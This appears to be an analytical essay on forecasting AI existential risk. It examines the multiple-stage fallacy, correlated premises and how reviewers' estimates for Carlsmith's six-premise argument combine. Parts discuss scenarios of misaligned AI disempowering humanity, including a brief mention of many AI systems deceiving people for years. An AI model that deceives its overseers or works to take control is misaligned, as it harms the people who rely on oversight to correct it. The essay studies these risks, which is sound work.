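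Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes Nate Silver's reasoning about the endgame, the last of the six stages. The party would go to extraordinary lengths to stop Trump, because it wants a reliable and electable nominee and he seemed to be neither. That was reasonable in 2015, but a candidate who reaches the endgame has already beaten five rounds of opposition, which suggests that the party is weaker, or the candidate stronger, than either seemed at the start.

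By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave about 75%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver estimated the odds of the last stages using his 2015 beliefs about Trump, without asking what he would believe after watching Trump win for months.

Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, because it concerns the stages still to come. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. But there are other explanations for his mistake. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* blames bias, and says that Silver's site FiveThirtyEight committed itself to the six-stages theory and wrongly stuck with it. A forecaster attached to a theory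 could make that mistake without multiplying probabilities.

### Kaufman's defence

The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities holds for any number of steps, so a wrong result means some probabilities are wrong or the list leaves out other routes to the outcome. Yudkowsky still advises against this style of reasoning, arguing that even Silver couldn't use it successfully.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky called ridiculous and egregious. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote in the original post explained. He had also tried to imagine having reached the later steps. For example, if technology had advanced far enough to scan and simulate a frozen brain, computers would probably be very cheap, so he thought the simulation was unlikely to cost too much. He knew of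 no alternative to simulation worth including, since he put the chance of physical revival below 0.1%. He said he had not been looking for a low answer, because he wanted cryonics to work and had decided before building the model what probability would persuade him to sign up.

He also conceded that it is very hard to fully absorb an imagined surprise, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they had a 75% chance of stopping the plan, and he later corrected this.

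Kaufman added that two bad examples can't show how often the method fails. Businesses routinely estimate what share of people will get through each step towards a purchase, and he says that multiplying these shares works much better than guessing the overall rate. Unlike people estimating AI risk, though, a company can measure each rate among the people who reached that step, which makes its figures automatically conditional, and it soon finds out if they are wrong.

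### When the premises share a cause

Failing to condition each step on the earlier ones can make the final estimate badly wrong, even when every figure looks reasonable. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has six premises, and a person thinks two kinds of world are equally likely. Each premise has a 90% chance of being true in a hard world, where alignment is difficult and governments are slow, and a 10% chance in an easy world. Within either world, the premises are independent.

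If someone asks her about any premise on its own, she should say 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. Multiplying the six averages gives:

0.5⁶ = 1.6%

But the correct method is to work out the probability of all six in each world and then average:

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = ½ × 0.531441 + ½ × 0.000001 = 26.6%

The correct answer, 26.6%, is 17 times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if she conditions each premise on the earlier ones being true. These conditional probabilities rise because each premise that turns out true is evidence that she lives in the hard world. If the first premise is true, the hard world is nine times as likely as the easy one, so the second premise has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

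| Premise | Probability on its own | Product so far | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 89% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 50% | 6.3% | 90% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.1% | 90% | 29.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 1.6% | 90% | 26.6% |

A general formula explains the difference:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

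E means the average over the possible worlds. X is the probability of the first premise in whichever world is real, and Y is the probability of the second. The covariance, Cov(X,Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high in the same worlds. In this example, both are 0.4 above their average in the hard world and 0.4 below it in the easy world, so the covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding this to the product of the averages, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives the 41% in the table. Multiplying the averages alone leaves out the 0.16, and a similar term at every later step.

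The covariance can also be negative. If the second premise were unlikely in the worlds where the first was likely, the probability of both would be 0.25 − 0.16, or 9%, and multiplying the averages would overstate the risk.

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about how this applies to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, the trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment that follows. Carlsmith thought a limited disaster might make disempowerment less likely. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before being stopped, he expected a worldwide backlash, research bans, and perhaps threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares pointed to COVID-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to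 kill everyone. Carlsmith found this fairly persuasive, and said he had been thinking about revising his fifth figure to reflect a stronger correlation between the two premises.

Carlsmith gave conditional probabilities, so the gap between 1.6% and 26.6% doesn't measure his error, though he may not have adjusted them enough. In a discussion with Soares, he suggested that the premises could be linked by a very fast rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence in human institutions, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. The last of these links beliefs more than events. Carlsmith saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI will arrive, but someone who learned that Yudkowsky was right about one would have a reason to trust him on the other.

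### Which outcome needs many things to go right?

A model is *conjunctive* if the outcome requires every condition on a list, and *disjunctive* if any one of them is enough. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's six premises as an example of a conjunctive model and Soares's view of AI risk as an example of a disjunctive one. Soares thinks many things must go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe.

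Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, so the number of steps determines the answer. At 50% each, six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. He noted that Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and worried that it mostly reflected the format. His argument is weak evidence against Carlsmith's estimate, because Carlsmith's figures for the steps ranged from 40% to 95%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who shares some of Soares's concerns, reached 30% with the same six premises, so using this format doesn't necessarily produce a low number.

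Soares also found a small effect in his own estimates. With Carlsmith's three-premise version, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. He guessed that using six premises would lower his total, then quickly estimated all six and got 69%. He took this as a sign that he too wasn't adjusting enough for the earlier steps.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against biased wording by restating each premise as a positive claim about things going well. Soares replied that this doesn't address the problem. In the restated version, humanity survives if any one of the six claims is true, so giving each claim 50% puts the probability of survival at 63/64. He argued that the useful check is to list things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If there were three, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% (not his own estimates), the probability of survival would be only 22.5%. A person who accepted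 both that list and a 5% chance of catastrophe would have left 72.5% of the probability unassigned, and would have to change at least one of her answers.

Carlsmith replied that such a list assumes survival requires every item on it, which can't be certain. Humanity might survive even if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and a mediocre research community might be good enough if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

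Carlsmith also argued that some claims need more separate things to be true than others. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them has several parts, and it would be wrong to treat them as one. A good argument should have as many steps as its subject has, and anything that links those steps should be a premise itself. In Trump's case, a forecaster could have asked directly how likely he was to be an exceptionally good campaigner. Carlsmith thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two separate parts, that powerful AI arrives and that everyone then dies, and probably a third, that alignment is hard.

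Lifland's objection is more that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to imagine one AI system, or one group of systems, and to forget how many companies and governments could build another. He compares the problem to a board game, where good players look for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, such a position would be a world in which nobody is going to deploy a system that could disempower humanity. If 50 developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 39%. The right probability for a premise might therefore be very high, but readers would hesitate to give it because it would sound overconfident.

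Carlsmith agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad, because it would include misuse of well-behaved AI, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that dangers unrelated to AI were out of scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to avoid catastrophe.

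Restating a claim can't change its probability if the figures are consistent, so the dispute is about what happens when nobody does anything special. Listing the requirements for survival rules out muddling through, which is how people have dealt with most earlier dangers, while a list of requirements for catastrophe can make it easy to miss that the danger returns each time another developer builds a system. Carlsmith expects years of work with increasingly capable systems, during which people notice problems and withdraw the systems that cause them. Soares thinks people may not get a second chance with a dangerous system.

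The choice of steps matters most to someone with no firm views. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* states the argument behind the four survival stories as two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Someone who gives each premise 50% gets a 25% chance of doom, but using 50% for each of the four stories gave 6%. The first two stories are ways for the first premise to be false, and the other two are ways for the second to be. The estimate is lower with four stories because they split the same two questions into more steps, and each step still gets 50%.

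### Adding up too many routes

Lewis warns of the reverse error, in which listing many routes to disaster makes the total too high. Suppose someone lists 20 ways that AI could destroy humanity and gives each 5%, because a lower figure feels overconfident. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the right figure for each is 0.5%, the total should be about 10%. Adding routes makes the overestimate worse, just as adding steps to a chain makes the underestimate worse. Splitting an event into parts may also change how likely people judge it to be, even before they combine the figures.

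People rarely write this calculation down. More often they say that the case for doom is disjunctive, meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine them, so nobody can check whether any of them is probable. Carlsmith's method has the advantage that readers can see the probability he gives each step.

Ignoring a shared cause also understates the chance that a list of things will all go right. Suppose the six premises in the two-worlds example are requirements for survival, each 90% likely in a well-run world and 10% likely in a badly run one. Multiplying the averages gives a 1.6% chance of survival and a 98.4% chance of doom, but the correct chance of doom is 73.4%. If Carlsmith's critics are right that the premises for catastrophe are linked, the requirements for survival probably are too, and a pessimist who multiplies them has to make the same correction.

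### Giving each premise a range

People who are unsure about a premise sometimes give it a range, such as 10% to 90%. Multiplying ranges produces a spread of possible totals, so the final answer depends on which point in that spread they choose.

Suppose once more that each of six premises is equally likely to deserve 90% or 10%, but that this time nothing links them, so that each is settled separately. The mean of the product is still 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The median, the middle value, comes from three high figures and three low ones:

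0.9³ × 0.1³ = 0.07%

The mean is over 20 times the median because, one time in 64, all six figures are high and their product is 53%. That case contributes more than half of the mean.

The mean is the right figure for the probability of a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that disaster is certain and a 99% chance that it is impossible, the median risk is zero, but the probability of disaster is 1%. Putting wider ranges around Carlsmith's own figures can lower the median from 5% to below 1% while barely changing the mean, so the lower median doesn't show that the world is safer. If someone puts the same wide ranges on a list of requirements for survival, the median chance of survival falls instead, and the same uncertainty seems to make the world more dangerous.

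For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted under the name Froolow, Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step towards an out-of-control AI disempowering humanity. A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. His headline figure was 1.6%. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more.

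That figure is a geometric mean of odds. Calculating it for *n* estimates means converting each to odds, multiplying the odds together and taking the *n*th root, so results close to zero pull the answer down a long way. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%. A commenter on the essay used two coins to show why the choice of mean matters. The first is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with both equally likely. The probability that both coins land heads is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the correct overall probability is the average, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Someone relying on that figure would refuse a bet that pays $80 for two heads and costs $20 otherwise, even though the bet earns $5 on average.

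Another critic objected to mixing different people's answers. If an optimist gives 10% to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step's figure at random from one of the two gives an average total of only 2.6%. This method treats their disagreements on the six steps as independent, when they may all come from one disagreement about what the world is like. The two-worlds example showed the same problem.

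Bates replied by calculating the results with each person's answers kept together:

| How the answers were combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own answers multiplied together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Different people's answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers cut the ordinary mean by nearly half, though questions that people left blank may explain some of this drop. The choice of average accounted for most of the remaining fall to 1.6%. Bates had warned that the method was very fragile if the steps were correlated, but didn't think a halving mattered much when estimates already differ by a factor of ten or more.

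He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have never seen signs of alien civilisations. The spread of possible outcomes matters there because the paper is about how likely one particular result is. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of finding none. The overall probability of catastrophe, however, is already an average over the possibilities.

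The spread also shows which premises would tell people most about whether the risk is high or low, a use Bates considered more important than the headline result. In his survey, one of the most informative premises was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over. Self-described experts thought humanity would fail about three times in four, and the other respondents thought it would fail about half the time. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' totals.

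### Experiments on splitting a problem

Psychologists have tested whether people estimate better when they break a problem into parts, and the results depend on the problem. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, with the correct answers taken from almanacs. Some guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated several parts, which the researchers then multiplied. The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which is how many times too high or too low it was, so a perfect answer scores 1.

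| Quantity | Typical error ratio, direct guess | Typical error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year in the US | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown a year worldwide | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, but made them worse for three of the four smaller ones. Two earlier experiments, which MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed, showed a similar pattern. In one, splitting reduced the typical error on six very large and uncertain quantities from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3, but increased it from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller ones that people already roughly agreed on.

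MacGregor and Armstrong explain that splitting an estimate helps because people have trouble judging very large numbers and can work with familiar ones instead. But the parts have to be easier to estimate than the whole. When people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants, they disagreed about each part as much as about the total. Errors in the same direction also compound when the parts are multiplied, so if two parts are each 20% too high, the total is 44% too high. MacGregor's later chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, repeats that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

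It is hard to say which group AI risk belongs to. A p(doom) between 5% and 50% isn't extreme, and splitting did little good or some harm for quantities like that. But someone who can't tell whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million has the kind of uncertainty that splitting helped with. Also, the participants were estimating amounts, such as the number of cars that crash in a year, not the probability of one event given that several others had happened. An experiment on chains like Carlsmith's would need many predictions about events whose outcomes are now known, made both with and without splitting by people who didn't know those outcomes.

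Splitting the problem made people only slightly less overconfident. MacGregor and Armstrong asked participants how likely each answer was to be within 10% of the truth. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be that close, but 11% were. People who worked from parts expected 33% to be, but 9% were.

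## How can people who agree on most premises give very different numbers?

A varied group of people reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy and gave their own probability for each premise. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* includes a table of answers from twelve of them. The reviews date from 2021 to 2023, and the overall probabilities range from 0.00002% to over 77%.

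Open Philanthropy invited some reviewers because they already held well-developed views that were more pessimistic or more optimistic than the report's. It chose others to show how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. The range of their totals therefore doesn't represent the views of any profession, but the table shows how small differences between reviewers can produce large differences in their totals.

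The rows below show estimates from Carlsmith and five reviewers: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; the philosopher David Thorstad; Eli Lifland; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on forecasting. The second-to-last column shows the product of each person's six figures, and the last column shows the total that person stated.

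| | 1. Possible by 2070 | 2. Strong incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. High-impact failures | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
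| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

### Three moderate differences make a tenfold gap

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave exactly Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but his total is a tenth of Carlsmith's. Dividing one total by the other cancels the three premises they agree on and leaves:

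(65/25) × (40/20) × (95/50) = 2.6 × 2 × 1.9 = 9.9

Logarithms turn this multiplication into an addition, so each premise gets a share of the gap:

log 2.6 + log 2 + log 1.9 = 0.415 + 0.301 + 0.279 = 0.995

Dividing each term by 0.995 gives 42% for timelines (the first premise), 30% for disempowerment and 28% for catastrophe.

Logarithmic shares are less simple than percentage points, but they are the same whatever order the estimates are changed in. Changing 65% to 25% first lowers Carlsmith's total by 3.2 percentage points, out of a gap of 4.6. Making the same change last lowers it by only 0.8 points, because the other two changes have already reduced the total.

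Aschenbrenner said his two main disagreements with Carlsmith were about whether people could correct a misaligned system and whether losing control would be a catastrophe. Together, those account for 58% of the gap between their estimates. But the largest single share comes from timelines, on which he said he wasn't an expert. He put his total at about 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines.

Aschenbrenner expected competition to keep misaligned AI from disempowering humanity. He compared such a system to China, which he called very misaligned and probably power-seeking. Other countries restrain China, he argued, even though it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. Governments could also stop shipments of computer chips to a rogue system or fire missiles at its data centres. He thought AI could win only if one system suddenly leapt ahead of everyone, or if many systems deceived people in the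 same way for years.

Carlsmith replied that humans compete with one another all the time, but chimpanzees are still powerless. Similarly, AI systems could hold each other in check while people fell behind all of them. He also thought many systems could fail together for a simple reason: if nobody knows how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. This answers the objection that a takeover needs a single dominant AI, but it doesn't show that people would fall behind. Carlsmith thought the main disagreement was over how long other advantages, such as control of chips and better cybersecurity, could keep people competitive if they hadn't solved alignment. He considered those advantages mostly a temporary fix.

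Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for putting the probability of catastrophe at 50%. People would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals, so one that did take over would probably be only slightly misaligned, for example by maximising GDP and neglecting opera. An AI might also develop better values than ours, since humans developed a sophisticated morality even though evolution is a crude process. Carlsmith doubted that training a system to maximise clicks on a website would give it anything like human morality, and he expected most goals that differed from ours to lead to a bad future if a powerful enough system pursued them.

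They also agree less than it seems from their figures. Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith both gave 40% for alignment difficulty, but Aschenbrenner said the vast majority of his was for subtle misalignment, which is not how Carlsmith thought of the problem. They were imagining different machines, and this affected their probabilities for the last two premises.

Aschenbrenner may have lowered his total twice for the chance that disempowerment wouldn't be a catastrophe. He said his 20% for disempowerment mostly covered only catastrophic cases. The final premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, should then be close to certain, but he gave it 50%, partly because he expected the misalignment to be subtle. He noticed that his views didn't fit the framework well here. Using 95% for the final premise would have given him a total of about 1%, though his argument that AI might have better values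 supports a figure below 95%.

### A total that is higher than the product

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the same probabilities for incentives (90%), alignment difficulty (75%) and high-impact failures (90%). They differed by 12 points on timelines, 15 on disempowerment and 3 on catastrophe. Multiplying each person's six probabilities gives 30% for Lifland and 44% for Kokotajlo, a ratio of about 1.45. Timelines and disempowerment each account for a little under half of the gap.

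But Kokotajlo stated a total of 65%, more than twice Lifland's 30%. Their different estimates for the six premises account for 14 of the 35 points between the two totals. The other 21 are the amount by which Kokotajlo's stated total exceeds the product of his six estimates.

In the discussion of the reviews, Kokotajlo wrote that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his probabilities, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. If he thought he had set each figure a little too low, small corrections could have raised the product considerably. Six premises at 87% multiply to about 43%, and six at 93% multiply to about 65%.

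The table's summary of his review also lists an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists", which presumably means giving at least some weight to people who expect disaster. Minimal deference is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because he would have to give someone at 95% a weight of about 40% to get from 44% to 65% by averaging.

Kokotajlo may also have counted disasters that don't follow the six steps. The reviewers' form asked for the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true, but the heading in the published table is broader, and according to it, people didn't necessarily calculate their totals from the premises. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30% for the six-step path and about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. If Kokotajlo's 65% includes those other disasters, it should be compared with Lifland's 35–40%, which lowers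 the ratio between their estimates from 2.2 to between 1.6 and 1.9.

Garfinkel, an optimist, was similarly surprised that his figures multiply to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He thought that having so many steps might have biased his answer downward, and Carlsmith was sympathetic. Their surprise doesn't show which number was wrong, since Garfinkel's guess could have been too high. But comparing his intuitive 2% with Carlsmith's 5% shows a much smaller disagreement than comparing their products.

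### Two very low premises

Thorstad's total is about one in five million, which makes Carlsmith's more than 200,000 times as high. The same method shows where the gap comes from:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 0.87 | −1% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 20% | 4 | 11% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 48% |
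| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 80 | 35% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 0.97 | 0% |

Timelines have a negative share because Thorstad was more pessimistic than Carlsmith on that premise, which slightly narrows the gap between their totals. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for more than four fifths of the gap. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's figures for those two premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would have been 0.7%, higher than Aschenbrenner's or Garfinkel's.

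Changing only one of them would have made little difference. With Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, Thorstad's total would still have been about 0.009%. A product of probabilities can't be higher than the lowest one, so Thorstad's 0.1% would have kept his total at or below 0.1% even if he had given every other premise 100%. A high probability for one premise doesn't set a minimum in the same way. Raising Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty to 100% would only multiply his total by 2.5, to about 13%.

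Thorstad had two main objections. He wanted a more positive argument for the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. He still held the first objection in his 2026 paper, where he found none of the leading defences of the claim strong enough. But a claim that lacks a good argument can still have more than a 0.1% chance of being true. To reach 0.1%, a person also has to think the claim was very improbable before hearing any arguments.

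One reader of the reviews laughed at Thorstad's total and told people to practise calibration. Another replied that very low credences aren't wrong in principle, because anyone who spreads 100% over millions of possibilities has to give most of them almost nothing. But he also found some of the reviewers' figures ridiculous.

Readers also can't easily tell what such a small number means to the person who gives it. The form asked reviewers only for a "loose sense" of their views, and explained probabilities through a choice between two ways of winning $10,000. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather bet on a ten-sided die coming up 1 than on the event. For Thorstad's total, the die would need about five million sides, and nobody has practice telling that bet from one on a die with 500,000 sides. If his 0.1% for alignment difficulty had been 1%, the ratio between his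 total and Carlsmith's would have shrunk by a factor of ten, but neither would have had much reason to act differently.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Whether two people seem close also depends on how someone measures the distance between them:

| Pair | Totals | Percentage points | Ratio | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith | 0.5% and 5% | 4.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
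| Thorstad and Carlsmith | 0.00002% and 5% | 5 | 250,000 | 260,000 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | 30% and 65% | 35 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Garfinkel and Carlsmith | 0.4% and 5% | 4.6 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Carlsmith and Kokotajlo | 5% and 65% | 60 | 13 | 35 |

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel wrote that Carlsmith's credence was closer to his own than to those of the most pessimistic analysts. If Kokotajlo stands in for the pessimists, this is true in percentage points, where Carlsmith is 4.6 from Garfinkel and 60 from Kokotajlo. It is also true in odds, but the ratio of Carlsmith's probability to Garfinkel's is almost the same as the ratio of Kokotajlo's to Carlsmith's.

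Percentage points are the right measure for someone deciding how much to pay to remove the risk entirely. By that measure, Lifland and Kokotajlo disagree far more than Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith do, and Thorstad's estimate is almost the same as Aschenbrenner's.

Ratios matter more for someone comparing AI with other dangers. Suppose a charity thinks another threat has a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's 0.5% would put AI below that threat and Carlsmith's 5% would put it above, so the 4.5-point gap between them changes the charity's decision. Lifland and Kokotajlo differ by 35 points, but both would put AI first.

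The ratio between two people's estimates can change when they give the probability of avoiding a catastrophe instead of the probability of one. Kokotajlo's probability of catastrophe is 2.2 times Lifland's, and his probability of avoiding one is half of Lifland's. Aschenbrenner's and Carlsmith's probabilities of catastrophe, 0.5% and 5%, differ by a factor of ten, but their probabilities of avoiding one, 99.5% and 95%, are nearly the same. Odds compare the probability of catastrophe with the probability of avoiding it, so the gap between two people's odds is the same size either way.

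Odds also show how large a likelihood ratio would close the gap between two estimates. Lifland would move from 30% to 65% on evidence 4.3 times as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. To reach Carlsmith's 5%, Aschenbrenner would need evidence with a ratio of 10.5, and Thorstad would need a ratio of about 260,000. A single experiment might persuade Lifland, but Thorstad would have to learn that he had misunderstood something basic about the problem.

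### Counting how much people agree

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith agree exactly on three premises out of six, but that count depends on how Carlsmith divided the argument. Someone could combine incentives with alignment difficulty, and combine the last three premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 25% |
| There are strong incentives to build them, and safe ones are much harder to build | 32% | 32% |
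| Their failures do great damage and end in catastrophe | 25% | 6.5% |

Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner now agree on one premise out of three. Combining the last two rows gives 7.9% for Carlsmith and 2.1% for Aschenbrenner, which leaves no premise they agree on, though their totals haven't changed. Adding premises can just as easily increase the agreement. One commenter on the reviews imagined adding factors such as "false vacuum decay hasn't happened yet", meaning that the universe hasn't suddenly collapsed. With ten premises like that added to the original six, Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner would agree on 13 out of 16.

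People who agree on most premises can also reach very different numbers if the one they dispute decides the outcome. Two doctors may agree on a patient's age, weight and blood pressure but still disagree about her health because only one of them thinks her tumour is malignant. If two people both give five premises 90%, but one gives the sixth 90% and the other gives it 1%, multiplying the probabilities produces totals of 53% and 0.6%.

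Thorstad's case is partly like this, but he agrees closely with Carlsmith only on timelines and catastrophe, and differs by a factor of four on incentives. Aschenbrenner's case better shows how people with fairly similar views can reach very different estimates. His largest difference from Carlsmith on any premise is a factor of 2.6, and no single premise explains half of the gap between their final estimates.

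The premise that matters most can differ from person to person. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares wrote that most of his probability of survival came from humanity having more time than he expects. He put the chance that powerful AI doesn't arrive by 2070 at 15%, and the chance that it arrives without a catastrophe at only about 8%. An argument that alignment is easy would have to change his mind a great deal to affect his total as much as it would affect Kokotajlo's.

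The date in a premise can also hide a disagreement. Kokotajlo and Carlsmith are only 12 points apart on whether anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070, but for 2030, Kokotajlo gave 50% and Carlsmith about 20%. Kokotajlo thought this difference mattered little for decisions, while Carlsmith thought it could matter, especially to someone who thinks AI is more dangerous if it arrives soon. The later premises all assume that powerful AI has arrived, so Kokotajlo was mostly estimating them for a world in which it comes within about ten years. A person with longer timelines would imagine governments and researchers having decades to prepare.

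### What the same people have said since

All five reviewers' estimates in the table predate ChatGPT, and some reviewers have since changed their views or answered different questions. Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10% is at least 20 times Aschenbrenner's old figure.

Kokotajlo gave 70% in an interview released in July 2026. *Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026) explains that this is the probability of a very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control, with extinction as only one possibility. Kokotajlo's earlier 65% was for an existential catastrophe by 2070, so the five-point rise may not reflect any change of mind. He and Lifland worked together on *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast of how AI might develop, published in 2025, even though one of their totals in the table is more than twice the other.

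Aschenbrenner has since become known for a much earlier date, 2027, by which he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as able to automate complex work such as AI research. An article in Lawfare disputes this claim. The 2027 date doesn't directly replace his 25% for timelines, because in 2021 he expected the systems Carlsmith described to come later than other very capable AI. According to Dubach in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he remains fairly optimistic about alignment and thinks the methods researchers now plan to use will probably work. If he raised his figure for timelines to 95% and kept his other five figures, his total would be about 2%.

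## How can people with the same number disagree on most premises?

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, each gave a total probability of 2% but disagreed about nearly every premise behind it.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Wallace | Engineer | Engineer's figure divided by Wallace's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
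| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 50% | 0.63 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 95% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 75% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 6. Catastrophe | no answer | 70% | 0.7 |
| Product | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.3 |

Wallace left the last premise blank. Counting it as certain, the product of his answers is 1.7%, close to the 2% he stated. He and the engineer differ by an average of 52 percentage points on the five premises they both answered.

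The engineer gives higher figures for timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which alone would make the engineer's total 29 times Wallace's. Wallace gives higher figures for the other three premises, which reduces that ratio by a factor of 22. Most of the cancelling comes from two premises. The engineer's probability that such systems will be possible by 2070 is nine times Wallace's. Wallace's probability that they will do great damage, if they are hard to align and people have strong incentives to deploy them, is nine and a half times the engineer's.

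Wallace suspected that learning to build such systems is closely tied to learning to understand their goals, and he doubted that people would teach an AI its goals through anything as crude as training data. The engineer trusted warning shots (accidents bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from) to prevent larger failures. The engineer also suggested that more capable AI might require better control over how it makes decisions, which is close to Wallace's point. Yet Wallace gave 30% for alignment difficulty and the engineer gave 80%.

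### How the same news moves them

If both learned that people can build these systems, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. The table shows how their estimates change as each further premise comes true.

| What they have learned so far | Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| People can build such systems | 17% | 2.5% |
| There are also strong incentives to deploy them | 21% | 5% |
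| Safe ones also turn out to be much harder to build | 71% | 6.3% |
| Deployed systems have also done over $1 trillion of damage | 75% | 63% |

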